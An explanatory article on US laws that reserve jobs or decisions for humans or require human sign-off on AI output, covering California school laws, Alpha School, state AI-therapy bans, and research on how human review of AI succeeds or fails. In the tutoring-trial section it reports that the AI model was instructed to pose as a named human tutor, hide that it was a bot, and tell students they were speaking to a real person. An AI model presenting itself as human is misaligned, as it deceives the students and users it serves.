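# Human-only jobs and human sign-off: two legal ways to keep people in AI-assisted work

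## Two ways of keeping people in work that AI can do

Artificial intelligence can grade exams, draft legal briefs and recommend that a health insurer refuse to pay for an operation. Legislatures that want to keep people in such work have mostly chosen between two kinds of law. Some allow only humans to hold certain jobs, such as teacher or therapist. Others let a machine produce the decision but require a person to review or approve it. Under either kind of law, a person can be present without doing much. An official who approves hundreds of machine decisions a day may satisfy the law without examining them closely enough to detect an error, a practice known as rubber-stamping.

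*Role reservation* is a legal rule that only a human being may hold a whole job or office. California adopted one for its public schools in June 2026, in a section of the Education Code. The section, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026), defines the terms for school employees and contractors to "mean a natural person".

A *reserved decision* is an act within a job, such as a verdict or a diagnosis, that the law requires a human to perform. Washington State created one in 2026 for prior authorization, in which a health insurer decides beforehand whether to cover a treatment. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), "Only a licensed physician or a licensed health professional" may refuse a request for coverage on grounds of medical necessity.

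A *sign-off rule* lets AI produce a decision or draft but requires a person to review or approve it. The Washington statute also contains one. Insurers may use algorithms to process and approve requests, but the algorithms "may not be used without human review to deny care".

The two Washington clauses can be hard to tell apart in practice. A physician who reads the patient's history and then decides has made the decision herself. A physician who opens a finished refusal and clicks to confirm it has reviewed something, and the file will show her name in both cases. The common phrase *human in the loop*, meaning a person inside an automated process who can approve, change or stop its output, covers both physicians. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition that keeps human input in the process "at some level", and judge it too vague to mean anything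 in practice.

### Four classes of American law

US state legislatures have produced many human-in-the-loop bills since 2025, with wording that varies from "oversight" to "meaningful review" to "involvement". In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Mishal Khan (2026) sorted the bills into four classes.

Simple human review is the least demanding requirement. Virginia's 2025 law on criminal justice forbids AI to make critical decisions without some "human involvement", but requires nothing more. Under Kentucky's 2025 law on the public sector, whether review is needed at all depends on the level of risk or how the AI is used. Some bills only require companies to report whether a person takes part. Others remove the duty to disclose the use of AI once any person has reviewed the document so, as Khan observes, a cursory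 glance can be enough to avoid disclosure.

Worker-in-command bills typically give the reviewer a right to "reject, modify, and override" the machine's output. The federal Right to Override Act, a 2025 bill, would let healthcare workers override a clinical decision-support system when, in their professional judgment, doing so is in the patient's interest. A California bill on critical infrastructure, SB 1011, would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have barred companies from designing systems or setting performance metrics that pressure workers to accept the model's recommendation. That deleted clause may have been more valuable, since workers can make little use of a right to override if using it makes them miss their targets. Another California bill, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes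 harm.

The third class gives more weight to the worker's own evaluation by requiring the reviewer to bring evidence from outside the machine. California's SB 947, which covers discipline and dismissal at work, was still a bill when Khan wrote, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. As summarized in Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the law requires a human to corroborate a decision using relevant supporting information when an employer relies primarily on an automated system. A Washington bill on school discipline, SB 5956, similarly requires an independent human investigation before a school acts on an algorithm's prediction about a student.

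Khan's last class protects named functions, tasks and decisions. An Illinois nursing bill, SB 3702, would bar AI from nursing assessments, care plans, and decisions on triage, admission, discharge or transfer. A 2025 Texas law prohibits using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits. These are reserved decisions, while Khan's other three classes are sign-off rules of increasing strictness.

Role reservation goes further than any of Khan's classes, which govern how an employer handles a decision or a task but don't require the employer to have a person in the post. Under the Illinois bill, a hospital could still give software every nursing task that the drafters left off the list. Reserving the whole job would at least keep those tasks attached to a human post. Khan therefore distinguishes human-in-the-loop provisions from the campaigns to prohibit the replacement of teachers, court reporters,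 therapists, college faculty, physicians, nurses and public sector workers.

In another respect, role reservation requires less. A rule that a teacher must be a natural person does not by itself stop that person from submitting the machine's grades without reading them. The third of Khan's classes would at least require some independent evidence.

### What the person is there to do

Lawmakers who put a person into an automated process seldom say why. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles such a person might fill, and argue that nobody can tell whether the person helps until the law or the system's designer has named the role. They also warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A policymaker notices a weakness in the algorithm, adds a human who lacks it,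 and assumes the combination will have the strengths of both. But the combination creates new problems, such as that people struggle to stay vigilant while a machine does the work.

Catching errors is the most familiar purpose. Crootof and colleagues divide it into correcting plain mistakes, correcting bias, and fitting a general recommendation to a particular case. For the last, they imagine a system that estimates a treatment's risk assuming that a blood transfusion is available. The estimate may be sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one, and a physician who knows the patient can adjust it.

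Accountability is a different aim. A person can legitimately answer for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Otherwise they are a "liability sponge", or what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control.

Arguments from dignity come in a strong and a weak form. On the strong view, letting a machine make a significant decision about a person treats that person as an object, and a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. On the weaker view, the human matters because they can listen, give reasons and hear a challenge. The strong view supports role reservation, or at least a reserved decision, since a reviewer who never meets the affected person shows them little respect. On the weaker view, a sign-off rule could be enough, provided that the reviewer understands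 the machine's output well enough to explain it.

None of the nine roles is specifically about maintaining skills. The closest is resilience, in which a person serves as a backup when the automated system breaks down. That person has to be able to do the work unaided, and people keep that ability by practicing. A sign-off rule gives them practice in checking, while role reservation gives them practice in the work itself, but only as long as they still do it.

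A person can also be kept in a process to preserve a job. Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role, because the person fills it by being present, whatever they contribute to the result. They cite the legal scholar Frank Pasquale for the defense that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to the governance of communities, and that wages pay for the consumption the economy depends on. They object that protecting jobs can harm other people. Protecting doctors' jobs is hard to justify if the protected doctors injure more patients, and keeping truckers at the wheel may mean more accidents and more expensive shipping. They add that professions tend to present job protection as error correction, which hides other remedies, such as requiring the algorithm to perform better.

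The remaining roles are to slow a process down, to help users deal with a system, and to serve as proof that somebody has done something about automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop today fill that last role, as proof.

The powers a person needs depend on the purpose they serve. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions must understand them but could do without the power to change them. A liability sponge, who is there to take the blame, needs only to be present. Role reservation can protect jobs directly because it requires a human to hold the post. Whether it also catches errors depends on what that person does, which needs the same tests as under human sign-off.

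### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) provides such tests. It assumes that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and identifies four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably.

*Causal power* means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone overseeing a factory robot might need a stop button, while for someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants, the freedom to disregard the ranking may be enough. A broken stop button is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organization ignores by default.

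*Epistemic access* means that the person knows enough about the situation, even if not everything, to see that something is going wrong and how to fix it.

*Self-control* means that the person can choose a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion or tedium can make this impossible. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person cannot stay attentive, the fault lies with the job.

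*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk. An employer that rewards speed alone works against this one.

The first three conditions together are enough for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, catching errors and accountability increase or decrease together. A reviewer who could not fairly be held responsible for missing an error was not in a position to catch it reliably either. The equation does not cover dignity or employment, which a law might serve even where oversight fails.

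These conditions help explain three recurrent problems. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. The person stops looking for that evidence. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. Over the years, it reduces epistemic access. A *responsibility gap* exists when harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. This happens when the person nominally in charge lacked power or knowledge, and no one else had them either. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight in which a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. Feelings of responsibility are weak evidence of actual responsibility,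 but overseers who feel detached from the outcome may also watch it less closely.

Ben Green surveyed 41 oversight policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do the oversight. The evidence is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and many others in which people relied too much on machines or overrode accurate outputs.

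### When review adds errors

Both kinds of mistake belong in the accounts, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *d* of those errors, and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the outputs that were correct. The errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *d*), and the ones the reviewer introduced, (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore

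*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If an AI has a 5% error rate, 50 of its outputs in 1,000 cases are wrong and 950 are right. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors leaves 35. If the same reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs, that adds 19 errors. The total is then 54, or 5.4%, which is worse than no review. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides the same 2% leaves 20 errors and adds 19, for a rate of 3.9%.

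| AI error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*d*) | Correct outputs wrongly overridden (*f*) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no review | no review | 5.0% |
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 1% | no review | no review | 1.0% |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 2.4% |

Review reduces errors only when *d*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *d* is the share of AI errors the reviewer catches, *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides, and *e* is the AI's error rate. At an AI error rate of 5%, the threshold is 19, so a reviewer who wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs must catch more than 38% of the errors to reduce the total. At 1%, the threshold is 99, and the same reviewer adds errors overall even if he or she catches every AI error. Reviewers therefore need to be more discerning as the AI becomes more accurate. Wilson and colleagues report a similar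 pattern from a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies. Overall, combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI outperformed the people and improved it where the AI did not.

Human review can improve results when the machine is bad. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that, without human involvement, accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not monitor, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues cite a later audit that found 93% of its determinations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the accusation. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap may not reflect the effect of review alone, and a process that wrongly accuses people 44% of the time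 is still a disaster. But when a system is wrong 93% of the time, almost any review will help.

When a law reserves the work as well as the post for people, the error rate of a person working alone, *h*, matters too. If *h* is 10%, even the weakly reviewed AI, at 5.4%, makes far fewer errors, so reserving the work exposes the public to more mistakes. If *h* is 3%, the person alone makes the fewest errors. If *h* is 4.5%, the person makes fewer errors than the AI with a weak reviewer but more than the AI with a good one, so the better arrangement depends on the quality of the review. Automation bias lowers *d*. Deskilling lowers *d* and also raises *h*, so a long period under a sign-off rule could make reserving the work for people a worse alternative.

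Regulators can seldom observe *d* or *f*. They can usually get the *override rate*, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, but reviewers of very different accuracy can have the same rate. The weak reviewer in the example overrides 3.4% of outputs, or 15 errors and 19 correct answers in every 1,000. A reviewer who caught 68% of the errors and never overrode a correct answer would have the same override rate, with a final error rate of 1.6%. The formula also counts all errors equally, though wrongly refusing treatment and needlessly approving it are hardly equivalent.

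### More output than anyone can read

The share of errors that a reviewer catches depends on how much there is to review. AI agents, programs that carry out long series of steps without a person directing each one, have greatly increased that amount. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who must follow an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate results, all generated faster than they can meaningfully review. The agent keeps asking for permission to continue, and users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. If agents raise the caseload in the example above from 1,000 to 10,000, and the hurried reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, the number of errors that get through rises from 39 to 540.

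A small study gives some idea of how this feels to the person doing it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The setting was a workshop and no real grades were at stake, but the participants were used to doing this work themselves. It is hard for overseers to sustain fitting intentions when they find the job pointless.

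Mitchell and colleagues also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that long use of automated systems weakens the vigilance and skill that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and they concede that some people will think the effects are modest and expect users to adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the person has to authorize while the plan is still running.

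Their remedies address the quantities in the formula. Employers can measure *d* by planting known errors in the output and counting how many the reviewer catches, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is also workplace surveillance. Reviewers can record their own view before they see the machine's answer. Sterz and colleagues describe another approach, in which the machine decides alone when it can narrow the answer to a single option with high confidence, and refers the rest to a person. On certain tasks, restricting the person's choice to the machine's shortlist made the joint decisions more accurate. A law that requires review of every output prohibits letting the machine decide alone, and spreads the reviewer's attention over easy cases as well as hard ones. Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to perform the underlying task regularly without AI, so that somebody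 in the organization still knows how to do it.

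## Teachers: laws that school and university staff must be human

California has passed four laws since 2024 that reserve jobs in education for humans. The first, AB 2370, applies to the state's community colleges, public two-year institutions with about 1.9 million students. The bill that Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes introduced would have stopped colleges from using AI to replace faculty in "academic instruction to, and regular interaction with, students", but she dropped that clause two months later. The law that Governor Newsom signed in July 2024 covers only the "instructor of record", the teacher officially responsible for a course, who "shall be a person who meets the minimum qualifications" for faculty (CalMatters, *AB 2370*, 2024). The change narrowed the bill from protecting the activity of teaching to protecting a position. The Office of Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes (2024)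 confirmed that colleges could still use AI to help with course development, grading and tutoring.

Legislative staff knew of no community college that had replaced a teacher with AI. The California Assembly Committee on Higher Education (2024) reasoned with some amusement that faculty ought to resemble the students they serve and should therefore "also identify as people". The bill's sponsor, the Faculty Association of California Community Colleges, was more worried, arguing that teaching depends on personal connection and that replacing professors could lower wages and weaken professors' control over the curriculum. The committee asked whether colleges and unions should settle the question in local bargaining, and whether the state would now have to specify a human for every job that people had always assumed a human would do.

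The legislature did much of that defining over the next two years. SB 241 (2025) extended the community college rule to librarians, counselors, administrators and several other positions. The California Assembly Committee on Higher Education (2025) persuaded Cervantes to add a clause that leaves staff free to use AI tools. SB 928, signed on 27 August 2026, does much the same for the California State University's 22 campuses. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026), "A California State University faculty employee shall be a person" who meets the trustees' rules for the position. The term covers professors, lecturers, librarians, counselors and coaches, including part-time and temporary staff.

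The California Assembly Committee on Higher Education (2026) noted that this list mirrors the definition in the faculty union's contract. The university had already bought ChatGPT for all its students and staff, at $16.9 million for the first 18 months and then $13 million a year for three more years. SB 928 does not affect that arrangement. KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* reported that there had been few attempts to replace professors with AI.

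No legislator voted against AB 2370, SB 928 or the public school law, AB 2148, on the floor of either house. Laws that pass so easily seldom impose much of a burden on anyone, and AB 2148 did so only after losing most of its provisions.

### How AB 2148 shrank

AB 2148 covers public schools from kindergarten to grade 12. It requires teachers, principals, administrators, counselors, nurses, psychologists and social workers, among other employees, to be natural persons, as well as any "contractor performing services in a public school". Newsom signed it on 30 June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as EdSource reported.

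The version that reached the Assembly's education committee in April would have done much more. It would have let school and university staff refuse to use any educational technology, or to direct students to it, without risking their jobs. It would also have allowed schools to deploy only software that staff could easily turn off, and barred them from disciplining an employee based on information that AI had produced or transmitted.

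The Small School Districts Association objected that the bill's definition of educational technology covered the systems schools use to record attendance, submit grades and write to parents. It said that if some teachers opted out, their students might lose access to materials, and that students with disabilities depend on such systems for their accommodations. The California Assembly Committee on Education (2026) added that teachers might gain the right to switch off security cameras. It also noted that a state working group was due to publish guidance on AI in schools within months. Its staff recommended deleting the provisions on technology and discipline and strengthening the requirement that employees be human. The legislature made these changes on 13 April, and by June nobody had registered opposition with the Senate's education committee.

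The California Senate Committee on Education (2026) wrote that the remaining bill "functions primarily as a statement of legislative intent". Its analysis still included a statement from the bill's author, Al Muratsuchi, about protecting educators from having to use technology that undermines their judgment or from being evaluated by it, although the clauses that would have done this had been removed seven weeks earlier.

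Those clauses were badly drafted, but they would have given teachers some power over the machine, which is the first of the four conditions for effective oversight. A narrower version might have let a teacher disregard an AI-generated grade while still requiring her to take attendance on the district's software. California returned to the subject of AI-based discipline in September, with its law on dismissals.

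CFT (2026), a union of roughly 120,000 California education workers that co-sponsored the bill, argued for the part of it that survived. Its letter describes a teacher who knows what will motivate each of 25 students, and calls trust between teacher and pupil the foundation of lasting success. It also says that AI "does now and always will fall far short" of a trained teacher. The research available to the legislature could hardly support such a confident forecast, or the opposite one. The Assembly committee cited a Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools, only 20 of which contained strong causal evidence in any direction.

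The law bars a district from appointing software as a geography teacher, but it does not require the district to appoint anyone to teach geography. Read literally, the contractor clause would also exclude companies, because they are legal persons but not natural persons. The legislature presumably did not mean to stop schools from hiring staffing agencies, and a court would probably look for a more sensible reading.

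Illinois regulates instruction more directly. Its community college law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201*, took effect on 1 January 2026. The faculty member who teaches a course must be a qualified individual, and a course may not "use artificial intelligence as the sole source of instruction" in that person's place. The bill's first version had no qualifier like "sole", according to the General Assembly's summary in *HB1859*. The final text seems to allow a course that software teaches for fourteen weeks and a professor teaches for one.

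In New Jersey, Assemblywoman Heather Simmons introduced an "Educators Before AI Act" in September 2026 that would require public school employees to be human. She acknowledged that AI had not replaced any teachers in the state but wanted safeguards in place before it could, according to News 12 New Jersey's *NJ bill would prohibit AI from replacing teachers in public school classrooms* (2026). The bill was awaiting action in the Assembly at the time.

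### Alpha School and the emptied post

CFT gave one example of replacement, writing that technology "has replaced every single teacher at two private schools" in California, both run by Alpha School. Alpha's pupils learn core subjects from software for about two hours a day and spend the rest of the day in workshops on skills such as public speaking. Tuition is $45,000 to $75,000 a year, and the chain planned to grow from a dozen campuses to roughly 50 in the 2026 school year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026).

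Alpha disputes the union's description. Alpha School's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the school "absolutely has educators", whom it calls guides and pays six-figure salaries. They mentor children, set goals with them and run the workshops, but software handles "routine academic instruction". MacKenzie Price, a co-founder, said "We don't have teachers" in remarks reproduced at downes.ca, before describing the many adults in the room who work as coaches. A parent who reviewed the school after a year, in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, considered the guides to be teachers under another name. The parent also found no generative AI in the children's learning platform and likened it to a "turbocharged spreadsheet checklist".

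The adults are still there, contrary to the union's claim, but the union is largely right that software has taken over their teaching. A law that only covers who holds a post can be met whether that person or the software does the teaching.

AB 2148 does not apply to Alpha's campuses because they are private. But a publicly funded charter school could copy the model, and Arizona approved one affiliated with Alpha, Unbound Academy, in December 2024. Its guides were to serve mostly as motivators and emotional support, Price told Education Week (2025). If a California charter school did the same, it would comply with AB 2148 because every guide would be a natural person. California's separate rules on teaching credentials might still stop it, since Alpha does not require guides to be licensed teachers. But CFT had asked for a law to ensure that "this model never reaches public schools", and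 the enacted definition does not ensure that. The Illinois wording might, if it applied to schools, because a subject that pupils learn entirely from AI has no other source of instruction. The clause that Cervantes deleted from AB 2370 would also keep the model out.

Role reservation protects the jobs that an employer chooses to keep, but has little effect on how many it keeps, because the employer can still give much of the work to software. Suppose a community college professor teaches four sections of algebra. If software explains the material, sets the exercises and grades them, the college could make her the instructor of record for twelve sections and cut two of every three algebra posts as people retire. This would comply with AB 2370, which requires a qualified human in each remaining post but doesn't limit workloads. Union contracts may limit them.

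Boston University provided an early example of how teaching work can move to AI before the job does. During a strike by graduate students in 2024, a memo suggested that faculty could use AI to cover for their absent teaching assistants. The California committees cited the memo as a reason for concern about replacement. Yet the California law would have permitted a professor to do this, because the professor would have remained the instructor of record.

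If the human value of school lies mainly in trust and encouragement, as CFT suggests in its letter, then guides with whole afternoons for mentoring may provide more of it than a teacher with 30 essays to grade. Gerald LeTendre, an education professor at Penn State, objects to this division of labor between AI and guides. He told Axios that such schools risk conflating tutoring with teaching, and that AI tutoring should take place within "deep human contact with a highly qualified teacher".

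Guides are also in a weak position to oversee the software. Alpha selects them for their ability to motivate children, plan workshops and understand what support a pupil needs. Its criteria don't include knowledge of mathematics, and a guide who doesn't know the subject well may not notice a bad explanation. Even a guide who does notice might not be free to act. According to the show notes of the Mr Barton Maths Podcast, the host's hardest question for an Alpha leader was about being told not to step in and explain fractions to a stuck child. A former teacher who spends years under such a rule would also get little practice at explaining fractions.

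Alpha reports that its pupils score in the top 1–2% nationally. But families who can pay its tuition differ from other families in many ways, so the scores do not show how much the software contributes.

### Tutors who approve an AI's messages

A trial in England tested human sign-off, in which AI drafts the teaching and a person approves it. No law required the approval, but it worked as it would under a strict sign-off rule. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by a team from Google and the education company Eedi, describes seven weeks of mathematics lessons with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. The students answered multiple-choice questions on Eedi's platform and received help if they got the first question in a unit wrong.

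The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive hints written in advance and 74 to receive tutoring by text chat. For each tutoring session, they then randomly chose whether a human tutor would write the messages or Google's LearnLM, a language model trained for teaching, would draft them. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each LearnLM draft before the student saw it. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers, instructed to revise each draft until they would be satisfied to send it themselves.

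The tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The students' results were as follows.

| Outcome | Written hints | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Eventually answered a question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
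| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because the students had no help with that question. The supervised AI did 5.5 percentage points better than human tutors alone, but the 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, ran from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that the supervised AI was better. That is encouraging for a small trial but far from conclusive, and the trial measured all the outcomes soon after the tutoring.

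The tutors approved 76% of the AI's drafts, and this seems to be mostly because the drafts were good. Tutors who had stopped reading would not have changed one message in four. About 44% of the changes adjusted the pace, often because the AI kept asking probing questions after the student had understood and wanted to leave. Another 20% adjusted the tone. To make these changes, the tutors had to be following the conversation. They also taught some sessions themselves on the same days, so they kept practicing the work they were checking. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said the AI's drafts had taught them new ways to ask questions, which is the opposite of deskilling, at least over seven weeks.

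The trial provides much less evidence about whether the tutors caught errors. The researchers reported only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts, but they looked only at the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so they would have missed any error that a tutor approved. Without a check of the other 2,691 messages, nobody can calculate the share of errors that the tutors caught. The researchers could have measured this share by planting a few wrong explanations among the drafts, though they would have had to keep any that tutors approved from reaching a child.

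Some of the tutors' responses also suggested how review might weaken at scale. Most tutors (82%) chose help with supporting several students at once as the AI's most useful feature. One said that she had become disappointed when a session came without AI suggestions. A company that wanted to cut costs would give each tutor more conversations, and tutors might then approve a larger share of drafts even if the drafts were no better.

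Students could not tell which kind of session they were in. They had consented to the possibility that tutors would use AI, but the model was instructed to pose as a named tutor and never reveal that it was a bot. One sample reply for rude students reminded them that they were "speaking to a real person". This was partly true because a tutor approved each message. Without that approval it would have been a lie, so the approval also made the product's claims about itself easier to defend.

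### Trials with less supervision

The English trial had no group that used the AI without supervision, so it did not measure what the tutors' approval added. A larger trial from September 2026, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), tested unsupervised AI, though on older students. The 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 23, received an hour of AI tutoring, an hour with an expert human tutor, or unrelated videos. All took practice versions of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, before and after. The AI tutors raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. Gains from AI tutoring were 0.6 points smaller than those from human tutoring, which the researchers judged close enough to call the two equivalent. They could also establish equivalence for the mathematics section by itself, but not for the verbal section.

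The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session, compared with a market rate of $75 an hour for a human tutor. Lawmakers who reserved one-to-one tutoring for humans would have to justify that difference, especially to families who cannot pay $75. But an hour of test preparation for motivated adults is a narrow part of education, and LeTendre's distinction between tutoring and teaching fully applies to it.

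*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and its partner Fab AI, reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teachers ran the lessons, and nobody had to approve each message. Results improved by 0.258 standard deviations, counting everyone assigned to the program whether or not they used it. That is enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

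Teachers might usefully supervise how students use AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI while 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. The gains lasted for students who had asked it to explain things but faded for those who had let it write the essay. The students chose how to use it, so the two groups may already have differed, and only 9% of users fell wholly into the second group. Still, a teacher whose job includes reading the essays can intervene when she sees a student handing over the whole essay to AI.

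## Therapists: state bans on AI psychotherapy

California's school laws reserve certain jobs for humans but let software do much of the teaching. When Illinois regulated psychotherapy in August 2025, it reserved the work itself for humans. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, only a licensed human may conduct therapy, and software may not hold the conversation with the client. A clinic therefore can't copy Alpha School by keeping its therapists as mentors while a chatbot treats the clients.

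Both chambers passed the act unanimously, and it took effect as soon as Governor JB Pritzker signed it, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR). IDFPR licenses therapists and enforces the act.

### The Illinois act, clause by clause

Under the central clause, no individual, corporation or other entity may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioral health. Its list of licensed professionals includes clinical psychologists, social workers, addiction counselors and music therapists. It omits physicians, presumably because the legislature wanted medical licensing law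 to keep governing psychiatrists.

A licensed therapist may use AI for two kinds of support. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes keeping therapy notes, finding outside resources for a client, and analyzing anonymized data on progress, as long as a professional reviews the analysis. A therapist who wants to use AI on a recorded or transcribed session must first explain the AI's purpose in writing and get the client's written consent. Agreeing to a company's general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The therapist keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use".

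The act then bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate directly with clients in therapy, or detect emotions or mental states. It also bars them from letting AI generate recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional". This last restriction is a sign-off rule, since AI may write the whole treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. The act sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't require the therapist to form their own view first.

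The therapist should still be a better reviewer than most, because she has talked with the client herself. If the AI's plan encourages a client to confront his brother, for example, she may remember from last week's session that the brother is violent. Because Illinois reserves the conversation for her, she has evidence that didn't come from the AI. Few of the state bills in Khan's survey require a reviewer to have such evidence.

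That advantage shrinks if AI also drafts the therapist's side of the conversation. In *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), the law firm Orrick reads the act as letting therapists endorse and deliver AI-generated messages that they judge appropriate. A therapist who treats clients by text could then work much as the English tutors did with LearnLM, approving or editing one draft after another. The act doesn't limit how many clients she could treat this way.

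The ban on detecting mental states protects the therapist's own reading of the client, but it is very broad. The blogger levon003 points out in *An Illinois AI therapy ban* that it rules out any system that infers a client's mental state from a session transcript. That seems to include software that checks for signs of suicide risk that a tired therapist missed. By contrast, a California law passed in 2025 requires companion chatbots to have procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts.

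The Illinois act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". It defines the first two as services provided by religious leaders and by people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction, so only the self-help exemption is useful to a company selling a chatbot. levon003 could find no clear line between self-help and therapy, and suspected that companies would present some products as interactive self-help. Representative Bob Morgan, who backed the act, expected residents to keep their relaxation and calming apps.

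After a hearing, IDFPR can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, with the amount depending on the harm done. The act doesn't specify whether treating 5,000 people with a chatbot counts as one violation or 5,000, so the maximum fine could be $10,000 or $50 million. The act gives injured clients no new right to sue.

### Nevada and the laws of 2026

Nevada adopted a similar measure in 2025, and five more states followed in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Most of these laws rest on the states' existing power to license mental health professionals. Some ban AI from providing therapy, some ban claims that an AI is a therapist, and some allow AI to be used with a professional's prior approval. Several states combine these rules.

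| State | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Ban on providing therapy; AI may draft treatment plans for approval |
| Nevada | 2025 | Similar to Illinois; therapists may use AI for administrative tasks |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | Ban on providing therapy; therapists may use AI if they approve the services first |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | Ban on AI that claims to be a mental health professional |
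| Maine | 29 July 2026 | Ban on providing therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | Ban on providing therapy; AI may talk with clients only if the therapist takes part live |
| Rhode Island | 1 January 2027 | Ban on providing or advertising therapy without a licensed professional |

Maine treats a violation as an unfair trade practice, so AI therapy falls under consumer protection as well as professional discipline. Rhode Island's law resembles Illinois's and also bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions.

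Tennessee's law is the narrowest. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system that advertises or represents itself as a qualified mental health professional. A chatbot that discusses a user's grief without claiming credentials would comply. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho enacted a similar law the same week, and that Utah allows mental health chatbots that make the proper disclosures.

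Vermont gives therapists the most freedom. They may use AI tools that meet federal medical privacy rules if they first review and approve "any mental health services", according to DHInsights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026). How much they must review depends on what counts as a service. A therapist would have to read every message if each one is a service, but if a six-week chatbot program is a single service, she might approve it at the start and not look at it again until it ends.

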